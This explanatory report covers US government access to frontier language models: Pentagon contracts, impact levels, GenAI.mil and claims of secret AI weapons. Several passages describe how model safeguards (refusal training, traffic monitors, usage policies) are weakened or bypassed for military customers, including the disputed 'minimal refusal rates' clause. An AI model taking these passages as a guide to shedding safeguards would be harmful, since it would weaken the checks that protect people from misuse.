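# Government access to frontier AI: what is documented about military and intelligence use of language models, and about claims of a secret AI weapon

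## What government access to a language model means and how to weigh the evidence

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use large language models, the kind of artificial intelligence behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In the United States, private companies build these models and the government buys access to them. Some of that access is public and routine, such as a chatbot that helps staff with paperwork. Some of it runs on secret networks, and officials disclose very little about it. This secrecy leads some people to suspect that states do far more with AI than they admit, or even to believe that one of them is already hiding an AI weapon far more advanced than anything on sale. The public record is mostly about the United States, because lawsuits and information requests there have brought out the most documents. The smaller record on China or Israel is therefore poor evidence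 that those states do less.

### Language models and the limits on them

A large language model learns from an enormous body of text to produce text, computer code and actions in response to instructions. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey that more than 100 independent experts wrote for governments, describes how developers make one. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the model while an algorithm adjusts its weights, the numbers that set how strongly its internal parts connect. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, they refine the model, partly by rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations in both stages. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, which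 is probably one reason governments have mostly looked to buy models instead of building their own.

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The main ones in American military use have come from OpenAI (ChatGPT), Google (Gemini), Anthropic (Claude) and xAI (Grok), which is now part of SpaceX. On its own, a model answers questions. Developers call it an agent when it has tools, such as a web browser or a file store, and can work through a task of many steps without new instructions at each one. Agents are riskier for a military customer because they can act on a mistake before anyone sees it.

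Three things can limit how a customer uses a model. During post-training, developers train most commercial models to decline certain requests, which is called refusal. Separate software can monitor traffic to and from the model and intervene. The customer also agrees to a usage policy, which is a set of contract terms that prohibit certain uses.

In Anthropic's lawsuit against the Pentagon, Judge Rita Lin described how these limits work on Claude (*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). (The Pentagon is the US Department of Defense, also called the Department of War since September 2025.) The commercial version of Claude has all of them. Claude Gov, the version for national security customers, has a much weaker monitor. It records a risk score for each prompt, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the monitor cannot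 intervene. The usage policy for Pentagon work is, in the court's words, "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic cannot enforce it by technical means or directly see what the Pentagon does with the model. A company can therefore forbid a use and never learn that its customer went ahead. This is why so much of the public fight has been over wording, especially "any lawful use", the Pentagon's contract standard under which a vendor may set no limit beyond the law.

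### Impact levels

Announcements about military AI often use terms like "IL5" and "IL6". These are impact levels, which the Pentagon assigns to cloud computing environments based on how sensitive the data is and how much harm its loss or corruption would do. They don't measure how powerful an AI model is, though readers often think they do. The definitions come from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA), which oversees the security of the Pentagon's cloud services, and the table follows DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025).

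| Level | Data it covers | Main connection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Public information and unclassified information of low sensitivity | The internet |
| 4 | Controlled unclassified information, which law or policy requires or permits agencies to safeguard | The Pentagon's unclassified network |
| 5 | Controlled information that needs stronger protection, and unclassified data from national security systems | The Pentagon's unclassified network |
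| 6 | Classified information up to SECRET | SIPRNet, the Pentagon's network for secret information |
| 7 | No definition in the guide | None given |

The numbering has gaps because DISA once had six levels and dropped 1 and 3 when it released an early edition of the guide, according to FedScoop's *DISA releases new cloud security requirement guide*.

The main change comes between levels 5 and 6. A level 6 cloud must run on equipment separate from the provider's other business, and only a company under contract to a federal department may offer one. Microsoft's *Department of Defense (DoD) Impact Level 6 (IL6)* describes it as a closed environment that connects only to SIPRNet. Yet DISA expects the infrastructure to be an exact or close copy of what the same company sells commercially. Moving a model onto a secret network changes who can see the data and the traffic, but does not by itself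 make the model more capable.

Level 7 is less clearly defined. An early edition of the guide had a section called "Beyond Level 6", on clouds for information above SECRET. DISA cut it in March 2016 "to alleviate confusion and any potential inaccuracy", according to its *Department of Defense Cloud Computing Security Requirements Guide Revision History* (2016). The January 2025 edition covers information up to SECRET and mentions only that the intelligence community offers approved clouds above that. On 1 May 2026, the Pentagon announced that eight companies would deploy AI at levels 6 and 7. The announcement, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements*, uses the term "Impact Level 7" without explaining it.

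Reporters had to define level 7 themselves, and their definitions differ. Breaking Defense's *Pentagon clears 8 tech firms to deploy their AI* (2026) calls it "a semi-official term" for the most highly classified systems. Federal News Network's *DoD strikes deals with major tech firms to deploy AI* (2026) defines it as "highly restricted data", and DefenseScoop's *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies* (2026) describes environments for top secret, highly sensitive or critical national security information. The safest reading is "something above SECRET", and public documents don't support a more specific one.

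### Four kinds of access

"The government has access to the model" can describe very different arrangements, and a good deal of confusion comes from running them together.

The simplest kind of access is buying an ordinary service. In 2025 the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, used the general commercial version of Claude, and the model refused some of its prompts. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign of malice in the refusals. The agency had bought a product whose safeguards suited the general public, and Anthropic worked with the government to adjust it. ChatGPT Mil, a version of ChatGPT for Pentagon staff, is close to an ordinary service. It runs at level 5, and ExecutiveGov's *War Department Adds OpenAI, Starshield AI Tools to GenAI.mil* lists its intended uses as planning, policy, logistics and administration.

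Running a custom model on a closed network gives a government much more. Anthropic's *Claude Gov models for U.S. national security customers* advertises models that "refuse less when engaging with classified information" and better understand intelligence documents and languages that matter to national security. As with Claude Gov, the vendor may see almost nothing of how the government uses the model. An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, gives a government even more freedom. The government needs no contract with the developer, its staff can remove safeguards more easily, and the developer cannot recall the model or monitor its use. This would be the obvious route for a state that wanted to use AI quietly, and it would leave the fewest records.

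Pre-release access means that a government gets a model before the public does. Usually this is for testing, in which government institutes in Britain and the United States examine new models for dangerous abilities with the companies' agreement. An intelligence agency might instead want an unreleased model so that it can use the model's abilities in its own work. Either kind of early access puts a government ahead of the public for a time, but it is not evidence that the government has anything the company lacks.

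The remaining kind of government access is compelled access. On 24 February 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's leaders and demanded that they accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the undisputed account in the court's order, he warned that he might otherwise force Anthropic to supply its services without restrictions by invoking the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. He also threatened to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a formal finding that lets the Pentagon exclude a supplier from sensitive systems. Three days later he chose the designation. The episode shows that a senior official was ready to consider compelling access, but not that any government has obtained a language model that way.

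### Four grades of evidence

Claims about secret programmes arrive with very different backing. Four words can keep them apart: documented, confirmed, reported and inferred.

A claim is documented if a released record or a court finding shows it. The Pentagon's use of Claude Gov since March 2025 is documented because the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California lists it among the undisputed facts. The court drew much of its account from Anthropic's side of the case, but evidence on this subject is rarely firmer, because the government did not dispute this point even though it contested nearly everything else.

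A claim counts as confirmed if a named official or a company states it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, as saying that about 90% of classified work had moved off Anthropic's models. Michael is in a position to know, but he also has good reason to want the switch to look smooth, so the figure should be treated with some caution until a record supports it. Official statements are sometimes wrong. The government's case for designating Anthropic a risk rested on a four-page memorandum by Michael, which mainly argued that Anthropic kept backdoor access to its models inside national security systems. The government backed away from this claim in court, and nobody now disputes that Anthropic has no such access.

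A claim counts as "reported" if it rests on unnamed sources. In May 2026 Breaking Defense wrote that the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service, was "reportedly" using Mythos, an Anthropic model not yet available to the public. The court's order from that August documents only that the government was discussing collaboration with Anthropic on Mythos in sensitive settings, which makes the report more believable but doesn't prove it. Claims about a single product can also have different grades. Anthropic has stated that agencies "at the highest level of U.S. national security" use Claude Gov, but the claim that the models can run in top secret environments comes only from an unnamed person in Nextgov/FCW's *Anthropic introduces new Claude Gov models with national security focus* (2025). The court found that Anthropic holds a Top Secret facility clearance, but this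 doesn't establish where its models run.

A claim is inferred if someone concludes it from other facts. For example, Michael described the aim of the eight new agreements as "absolute decision superiority". In a July letter to Hegseth, Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) took this to suggest that the Pentagon meant to use the models in critical operations such as choosing targets. Her inference is reasonable, but the phrase is vague and could also describe faster logistics. Warren seems to have recognized this, because later in the letter she asks directly whether the Pentagon uses AI in target selection.

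Her letter also shows how much remains withheld. She asked for the full text of all eight contracts and complained that the Pentagon had told Congress only that they allow "lawful operational use" on classified systems. The refusal to publish is worth recording, but outsiders can't infer from it what is being hidden. A contract may be withheld because it permits something alarming, or because it contains prices and network details.

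### From the Google protest to "any lawful use"

The companies were once less willing to supply the military. In April 2017 Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, set up Project Maven to bring AI into military work, beginning with software that identified objects in drone footage. Google took part. When its employees found out, thousands signed a protest letter and some resigned, and in June 2018 the company announced that it would not renew the contract. It also published AI principles promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Maven at that stage used image recognition, not chatbots. The project continued after Google left, and its successor, the Maven Smart System, now runs language models.

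Until January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned "military and warfare" uses. The company then deleted those words but kept a rule against using its products to develop weapons or harm people. It said it wanted to permit some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools. Google dropped its promise on weapons and surveillance in February 2025. Its AI chief, Demis Hassabis, and another executive, James Manyika, argued that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments with shared values should work together to that end.

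That summer the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. By September 2026 Google and OpenAI let the Pentagon use their models for "any lawful government purpose", according to TechRadar's *Pentagon launches ChatGPT and Grok models tailored to 'warfighter needs'*. Google, which had withdrawn from image-recognition work for the Pentagon in 2018, is among the eight companies that agreed to put their AI on classified networks.

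### Three claims

Public argument about government access to frontier AI mixes up three claims, and people tend to treat each as evidence for the next.

The mildest claim is that states use commercial language models for military and intelligence work. This is documented for the United States, but it is still unclear how far the use extends and who sets its limits. A stronger claim is that states get the models before the public does. The evidence for this is mixed, and the answer depends largely on whether "get" means a few weeks of safety testing or real use by a spy agency.

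The strongest claim is that some state secretly holds a weaponised superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work and is used for military ends. Neither of the milder claims establishes this one, because a government can run Claude on a secret network, and get it months early, without owning anything beyond what Anthropic built. A lack of documents doesn't settle the matter either, since a well-kept secret would leave none. The claim therefore has to be tested indirectly, by asking how many chips, how much electricity and how many skilled people such a project would need, whether a state could hide all that, and whether governments behave as though they had already succeeded.

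## The Pentagon's contracts with OpenAI, Google, xAI and Anthropic

The contracts are the best evidence of what the US military has bought from the AI companies. The Pentagon announced the first of them in 2025 in a few paragraphs. In 2026, after a news site sued, it released more than 400 pages of contract papers and blacked out much of the text. The legible parts show that the companies agreed to do a good deal more than supply software, but it is much less clear how much say they have over what the military does with it.

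### The 2025 awards

On 14 July 2025 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO, 2025) announced awards to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, each worth up to $200 million. The awards paid for prototypes, and the companies would help develop "agentic AI workflows", or sequences of tasks that AI agents carry out, for warfighting, intelligence and office work. The office was already offering commercial models through an Army service to the Joint Staff and the combatant commands, which run military operations, and it had models running inside the Maven Smart System.

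The $200 million figure is the most the Pentagon may spend under each contract, not a record of what it has spent. The Pentagon committed $1,999,998 to OpenAI when it made the award in June 2025. According to HigherGov, a database of government contracts, the total was still about $2 million in March 2026. HigherGov lists Google's award at the same sum. These records may omit later or classified payments, so $2 million is better read as a minimum.

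Records of these deals are hard to find even when they aren't classified. The awards are "other transaction agreements", flexible contracts that fall outside the main federal purchasing rules. Poulson, in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed*, explains that these agreements don't have to appear on the government's public spending site. In February 2026, the main alternative database began sending visitors to a new site that requires an account. Poulson's example is OpenAI's $3.5 million contract with US Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, which HigherGov dates to October 2025 and describes as "AI platform training". The contract was worth more than the sum committed under OpenAI's much better known $200 million award, yet Poulson found almost no public discussion of it months later. A missing record is therefore not, by itself, a sign of a secret programme.

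OpenAI and the Pentagon also described the purpose of the June award differently. OpenAI said it wanted to help government workers "cut down on the red tape and paperwork" (quoted in Breaking Defense, 2025), while the Pentagon's notice described prototypes for "both warfighting and enterprise domains". Both descriptions can be true, but the contract papers released later are much closer to the Pentagon's.

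Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, is chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group that is often critical of the industry. She said that testing and risk assessment normally take significantly longer than these four contracts allowed. She also said that the Pentagon had recently halved the office that oversees operational testing of new military technology. Her comments don't establish that the military skipped testing, and OpenAI's contract, at least, lists testing among the company's tasks.

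### What the companies agreed to do

The Intercept, a US news site, obtained the papers under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to request federal records. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology helped with the lawsuit. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, from September 2026, is the fullest account of the papers. The site is hostile to the military's use of AI and has a separate copyright lawsuit against OpenAI, so its commentary calls for some caution. But neither the Pentagon nor the companies have disputed its quotations from the contracts, apart from one clause in OpenAI's papers.

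The contracts' stated purpose is to build prototypes that "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The applications include warfighting, automated decisions, logistics and intelligence. These terms could cover almost anything an armed force does, so an outsider can learn little from them about any particular product.

All four companies agreed to give the Pentagon access to their best language models, advise it on its AI strategy, and brief it on how their models perform and where the technology is heading. In return, the Pentagon may brief the companies on "operational missions and threats", show them its plans for adopting AI, and give them datasets for testing models on military tasks. Google also agreed to brief the Pentagon, in classified and unclassified sessions, on how America's adversaries use AI.

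The companies' engineers and policy experts also take part in tabletop exercises, in which participants talk or play through an imagined crisis. The Pentagon hoped this contact would allow "iterative refinement of frontier AI models" for intelligence analysis, cybersecurity and autonomous systems. Officers would help shape a model by describing a problem and trying the version the company adapted for it, which the company would then adapt again. Sophia Goodfriend, a researcher on AI and war at the University of Cambridge, told The Intercept that the papers appear to be the first explicit description of how closely the two sides work together.

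Goodfriend also thinks the contracts cast doubt on the companies' professed limits, because companies that claim firm red lines on autonomous weapons had signed up to work on "autonomous systems". This is a fair reason to ask questions but not much of a contradiction, since an autonomous system could be a weapon, an unarmed supply vehicle or a program that looks for intruders on a network, and the phrase alone doesn't establish which the companies worked on.

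The contracts also provide some evidence against the suspicion that the government secretly has much better AI. They require the companies to provide "risk forecasting, and threat ideation exercises", which means predicting what could go wrong with their next models, to help the Pentagon "avoid strategic surprise". The stated reason is that frontier labs have "a clear vision of the next wave" of the technology. If the Pentagon pays the companies to warn it about their next models, it probably doesn't have better ones of its own. A secret programme could still exist in an office that the contracts' drafters knew nothing about, but the requirement suggests that the Pentagon's main AI office regarded the companies as being ahead.

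Khlaaf also objects to this arrangement. She told The Intercept that companies have a conflict of interest when they report on the risks of their own products, and that their forecasts so far have offered little evidence and favoured dangers that suit them, such as an AI arms race. She would rather rely on independent assessment. But outsiders often can't examine a model before the company has finished it, so the Pentagon may have only the companies to ask about the newest systems, though it could still have someone independent check their answers.

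The Pentagon added items to the contracts as the work went on, but the government blacked out the descriptions, citing military secrecy and corporate confidentiality. The public therefore knows that the work expanded but not in what direction. The Intercept had received OpenAI's contract for use on classified networks but was still waiting for the equivalent papers from the other companies. The contracts record what people promised to do, but they don't establish whether a given exercise took place or what any officer has used a model for.

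### The "minimal refusal rates" clause

The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* quotes the disputed clause from an updated version of OpenAI's contract, numbered P00003. OpenAI was to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models" for national security problems. The contract defines these as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates", meaning they would turn down as few of the military's requests as possible.

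The evidence that OpenAI had agreed to this looked strong at first. The Intercept had requested only final, signed contracts, explicitly excluding drafts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate document, signed by OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI accepted version P00003 that day. When The Intercept asked whether the clause was in the final agreement, the Justice Department lawyer who represented the Pentagon said the document was the signed version.

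Hours later, after The Intercept had also contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the site to disregard this answer because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate. Trevor Tiedeman, an aide to the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, suggested that the document might be a draft, but said he wasn't sure what it was or why the Pentagon had handed it over. He promised a full explanation and then stopped replying. Some days later, the lawyer said the document was not the final version and that the correct one would follow, but gave no date.

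OpenAI's denial is more specific than the Pentagon's. Its spokesman, Nate Evans, said that the Pentagon had proposed the wording in an earlier draft and agreed to remove it after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon's spokesman, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase "does not appear in any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". Because of the word "active", his statement does not rule out that the phrase appeared in an earlier contract that has since been replaced, whereas OpenAI says it "never agreed" to such language.

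OpenAI itself confirms that the Pentagon asked for a model that rarely refuses, but whether OpenAI ever agreed remains open. The paper signed on 6 February doesn't settle this, because a draft and a final text could both have carried the number P00003. The lawyer's first answer is some evidence, but a lawyer working from a wrongly filed document would have given the same answer. The Pentagon could settle the question by releasing the version it calls correct, but it hadn't done so when The Intercept published. The next version of the contract, from 27 February, has the same heading about mission models, but the government blacked out everything under it.

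Even if OpenAI did agree, the clause would be less unusual than it sounds. Anthropic advertises that Claude Gov refuses less when it handles classified material. The consumer version of ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help prioritise targets for drone strikes, and a model that did the same would be useless for much military work. Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means few safeguards or none. It could also mean a model that answers questions about air strikes but still won't help anyone make a nerve agent. The document doesn't give a target refusal rate or list permitted requests, so an outsider can't tell how few refusals the Pentagon wanted.

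The Pentagon has since obtained adapted models of some kind. In September 2026, Vincent reported on early deployments of "military-tuned" frontier models. Their refusal rates are not public.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified networks

OpenAI signed its contract for classified networks on 27 February 2026, the day Hegseth moved against Anthropic for refusing to allow such use without bans on domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that the contract contained much the same protections Anthropic had wanted, and later called the deal "definitely rushed". In March The Intercept (2026) objected that the public had no proof of these protections.

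OpenAI published *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) the day after signing. It sets out three red lines. The military may not use OpenAI's technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as a "social credit" system. The company also published part of the contract and described how it plans to enforce these limits.

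Much of the enforcement is technical. The model runs only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones. OpenAI keeps control of its safety software, including classifiers, programs that sort a model's traffic and can flag forbidden uses. OpenAI says this control lets it check for itself whether the Pentagon has crossed a red line. OpenAI employees with security clearances also work on the deployment, and the company says it could end the contract if the government broke the terms. If this account is accurate, OpenAI can check how the Pentagon uses its model, which Anthropic could not do with Claude Gov.

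The contract papers support part of the account. OpenAI does place engineers with the military, and the contract allows them to go to "warfighting support settings", including combatant commands and units in a theatre of war. OpenAI presents its staff partly as a safeguard, but under the contract their job is to help government employees set up and use the system. The same engineer might do both, but someone whose job is to make the software work for a commander would be in an awkward position if they also had to report what the commander was doing with it.

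The contract also has a section called "System Oversight", which presumably covers who can monitor the model. The government blacked out all of it. The Intercept found no such section in the documents from Google and xAI, but those companies' contracts for classified networks remain unreleased and could contain one.

The contract wording OpenAI published is weaker than its red lines. The Pentagon may use the system "for all lawful purposes". The contract bars the system from directing autonomous weapons on its own, but only where "law, regulation, or Department policy" already requires human control, and it isn't obvious that any of them does. Warren points out in her July letter to Hegseth that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's policy, Directive 3000.09, calls for designs that let commanders exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over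 the use of force". That standard is looser than human control, and the Pentagon decides what counts as appropriate.

One of OpenAI's two answers is that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on board, which a cloud-only contract rules out. That is right for a drone that has to keep fighting after it loses its radio link, but a drone with a working connection could take instructions from software in a distant data centre. OpenAI is already working on something close to this. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Defends Pentagon Deal, Claims Safety Exceeds Anthropic’s*, it is on a team competing in a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms that obey spoken commands, and its models would turn the speech into digital instructions. A person gives the order there, and OpenAI says the work fits its usage policy.

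OpenAI also answers that the contract locks in the relevant laws and policies as they stand today, so the Pentagon can't widen its permissions by rewriting its own rules. The published excerpt only partly supports this. It cites Directive 3000.09 by date, which ties it to the 2023 version. But the phrase "law, regulation, or Department policy" has no date, and the excerpt cites surveillance statutes by names that stay the same when Congress amends them. The full contract may contain a clause that locks in the current versions of these too.

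OpenAI got firmer terms on surveillance a few days later. The original text prohibited "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information, consistent with existing legal authorities. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had argued that existing law has a serious loophole because the government can buy commercial datasets about Americans and use them for mass surveillance. On 2 March OpenAI published an amendment under which the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". The amendment specifically covers tracking people with purchased personal data. If Amodei is right, it forbids something the law allows. But it covers only intentional surveillance, which leaves out Americans whose data the military sweeps up while looking for someone else. It also opens with the words "consistent with applicable laws", and a government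 lawyer might argue that this limits the ban to what the law already prohibits.

OpenAI added that the Pentagon had affirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency, would not use the service without a new agreement. This assurance appears in OpenAI's summary but not in the contract language it quoted. Poulson noticed that OpenAI's contract with Cyber Command, the military's cyberwarfare branch, was active at the time. Paul Nakasone, an OpenAI board member, used to run both Cyber Command and the National Security Agency. The Cyber Command contract doesn't contradict the assurance, because Cyber Command is a separate organisation and "platform training" may only mean lessons for staff, but few readers of the assurance would have guessed that OpenAI already had such a contract.

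Critics, including Tech Policy Press, have asked why the government accepted restrictions from OpenAI that it had refused from Anthropic. OpenAI claimed to have the same restrictions with stronger enforcement, and the administration apparently agreed to them after accusing Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. The simplest explanation is that most of OpenAI's terms follow existing law, so the Pentagon gave up little by signing. Amodei took roughly this view in a leaked memo that called the deal "80% safety theater", though as Anthropic's CEO he was not a neutral judge of a rival's contract. The Pentagon may also have objected less to the restrictions than to how Anthropic insisted on them, or it may have wanted a replacement quickly enough to compromise.

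The published text mostly supports the critics on autonomous weapons. Their case on surveillance is weaker, at least since the amendment. OpenAI's technical controls could matter more than any of this wording, because software can block even requests that lawyers consider lawful, but the public has only the company's claims about those controls.

### The eight companies of May 2026

OpenAI said it had asked the Pentagon to offer the same terms to every AI company. On 1 May 2026 the Pentagon announced agreements for its classified networks with SpaceX, OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Oracle. Early reports, including Noury's in *Military Times*, left out Oracle. The Pentagon did not immediately answer a question about the agreements' financial terms.

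Of the companies on the list, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX make frontier models, while Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle are there largely to supply cloud computing. Nvidia is mainly a chipmaker, though it also releases open models. Reflection is a startup that plans to build open models but, as Warren noted, had yet to release any. Under Secretary Emil Michael wants American open models as an alternative to China's. Not everything on the list was new. According to Newsmax's *Pentagon Makes Deals With 7 Tech Firms for AI on Classified Systems* (2026), OpenAI confirmed that its agreement was the one it had announced in March. Amazon and Microsoft had long worked on classified systems, and it was unclear whether the new agreements changed much for them.

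Little is public about the terms. An unnamed person told reporters that one company's agreement calls for human oversight of missions in which AI acts autonomously or semi-autonomously, and requires that the AI be used in ways that respect constitutional rights. The Decoder presumed in *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force"* that the other seven companies had accepted the same terms as OpenAI. This is a guess, but a reasonable one, because the announcement's phrase "lawful operational use" is close to OpenAI's wording.

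Michael told the broadcaster CNBC that it would have been irresponsible for the Pentagon to depend on one company, and that he looked for other suppliers after learning that "one partner" didn't want to work on the Pentagon's terms. Warren suspects another motive, citing a *New York Times* report that officials hoped the deals would push Anthropic into dropping its objections. Both motives could easily be real, since a buyer with several suppliers is safer and has more leverage over each of them.

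The secrecy of these contracts matters more than it would for an order of trucks. Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law specialist cited in George Washington University's *Media Tip Sheet* (2026), calls the current system "regulation by contract" because the rules for military AI increasingly come from deals between the Pentagon and technology companies. She doubts that such deals are a good way to govern surveillance or autonomous weapons. A contract can set or omit a limit as important as one in a law, without the public debate a law gets in Congress and without most of Congress ever seeing the text.

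### Congress asks for the terms

In her letter of 6 July, Warren asked for the eight contracts. She also asked whether the terms were identical and whether the Pentagon had offered any company narrower language that it hadn't offered Anthropic. She asked how the Pentagon had picked Reflection, and whether any official had discussed that award with Donald Trump Jr. or his representatives. Other questions were whether the Pentagon uses AI in any military setting without human oversight, whether it runs AI on bulk data about Americans, and how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models before choosing one for a task. She set a deadline of 20 July and asked for unclassified answers as far as possible.

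No reply from the Pentagon appears to have been published, but a few of Warren's questions have been answered elsewhere. She asked whether OpenAI's terms in May were the same as in February, and the company had already told reporters that the agreement was the same. The papers released to The Intercept give some background on the 2025 contracts, but they don't include the final terms for the other seven companies. Her questions about targeting and bulk data can't be answered from contracts, because they concern what the military does.

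In September, Democratic lawmakers wrote to defence officials that they feared the Pentagon had prioritised adopting AI over governing it, and that this may have led to faulty military operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*).

In a letter of 7 October, Republican Senator Jim Banks warned of a different danger, that a disloyal employee at one of the AI companies could reveal how the military uses the models, steal their weights or plant a backdoor, IANS's *US senator warns of China threat in military AI models* reported. Banks cited a former Google engineer's conviction in January for stealing AI secrets to benefit businesses in China, but no new case at the companies in the May agreements. He asked the Pentagon to find out which assets the companies consider most sensitive and who has access to them. His concern makes sense only if the companies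 still hold much of the valuable technology.

A day later, Vincent (2026), in *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*, reported on a bill that would direct the defense secretary to create new reporting requirements for the commercial frontier models the Pentagon uses. The secretary would also have to create voluntary guidance for large AI contractors.

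## GenAI.mil: chatbots for the whole US military

GenAI.mil is a website where Pentagon staff can use commercial chatbots for unclassified work. The Pentagon opened it on 9 December 2025 to about three million service members, civilian employees and contractors. Officials often announce how many people use it, but they have published almost nothing about how well it works.

### What the platform offers

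GenAI.mil began with one model, Google's Gemini for Government. It runs at impact level 5, so staff can give it controlled unclassified information but nothing classified. Users need a military identity card and a connection to the Pentagon's unclassified network, according to a notice from the Air Force Materiel Command. Gemini can search the web and any documents a user uploads. The Department of War's *The War Department Unleashes AI on New GenAI.mil Platform* (2025) claims that web search "dramatically reduces" the risk of hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. The release gives no numbers to support this, and the site carries a reminder to double-check everything.

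Two more chatbots, OpenAI's ChatGPT Mil and Starshield AI's Grok for Government, joined Gemini on 31 August 2026. Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* that both also run at level 5. The Pentagon had planned to add Claude too, but its dispute with Anthropic ended that plan.

Many of the advertised uses are ordinary office work. Staff can use ChatGPT Mil to fill out travel forms, and an OpenAI official suggested that military logisticians might use it to reconcile supply and maintenance updates. In June 2026 the Pentagon moved GAMECHANGER, a search tool for more than 50,000 defence policy documents, onto the platform. Under Secretary Emil Michael said AI could draft a report to Congress in five hours instead of 200, according to Fortune (2026).

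Unnamed officials at OpenAI and the Pentagon told reporters that they don't want to use GenAI.mil's models for combat, according to Nextgov's *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* (2026). This is their stated intent rather than a rule, and Neowin's *OpenAI to deploy custom ChatGPT version for US military* reports that the safeguards on GenAI.mil's models are meant to support all lawful uses. Combat can be lawful. The network limits combat use more firmly, because staff can't put classified target data or war plans on it.

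That barrier may not last. DefenseScoop (2025) reported that when the site opened, Michael spoke of taking the models to higher classification levels. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, repeated the plan in mid-2026. In *Cameron Stanley*, Edwards (2026) wrote that the platform already hosted several companies' products at levels 6 and 7. Edwards probably confused this with the May agreements for classified networks, since Stanley was still describing the move as something the Pentagon was "looking at".

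Unclassified work can also be more sensitive than it sounds. Garrett Lee, a sales executive at the technology company Broadcom, gave a hypothetical example in MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*. If someone gave an AI system maintenance schedules, supply data and deployment plans, then asked which units would struggle over the next 60 days, the answer would be a list of military weaknesses that no single document contained. Broadcom sells security products, so Lee has a commercial interest in raising this concern, but his reasoning is sound.

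### Task Force Lima and NIPRGPT

The Pentagon experimented with chatbots for more than two years before GenAI.mil. In August 2023 the deputy secretary of defense set up Task Force Lima to develop, evaluate and monitor generative AI across the department, according to CDAO's *Task Force Lima Executive Summary* (2024). The task force studied hundreds of possible uses and sorted them into 15 areas, some for warfighting and some for management, such as finance and health records. In December 2024 the Pentagon replaced it with the AI Rapid Capabilities Cell, which later drove GenAI.mil.

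In June 2024, the Air Force Research Laboratory released its own chatbot, NIPRGPT, named after the Pentagon's unclassified network, NIPRNet. It gained 80,000 users in three months and eventually passed 700,000, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Brings ChatGPT into Its Official AI Tool Set*. The Army, which had a rival chatbot called CamoGPT, blocked NIPRGPT from its networks in April 2025 over cybersecurity and data concerns.

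GenAI.mil's arrival led the Air Force to close NIPRGPT on 31 December 2025, months ahead of schedule. Users had three weeks to move their work and no export tool, according to DefenseScoop's *Air Force sunsetting NIPRGPT generative AI platform by Dec. 31*.

### How many people use it

In May 2026 the Pentagon reported that more than 1.3 million people had used GenAI.mil in its first five months. They had written tens of millions of prompts and deployed hundreds of thousands of agents, according to a summary by Goargula AI News (2026). The number of users passed 1.6 million in June, according to CDAO (2026), and Stanley put it at 1.7 million soon afterwards. In September the Pentagon's top AI officer said that the platform had more than two million users in a single week (Graham, 2026).

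These figures are confirmed, but outsiders cannot check them. The totals up to the summer include anyone who had ever used the site, even once. The September figure is more informative because it covers a single week, and it suggests that more than half of the Pentagon's workforce now uses the platform regularly or at least tries it.

The earlier totals look less impressive next to the number of prompts. CDO Magazine's *Pentagon Expands GenAI.mil as AI Adoption Accelerates Across Military Operations* (2026) cites a Pentagon post from May that reported 1.3 million users and more than 57 million prompts. That is about 44 prompts per person, or roughly two a week. The average surely includes some people who used it all day and many who tried it once and left.

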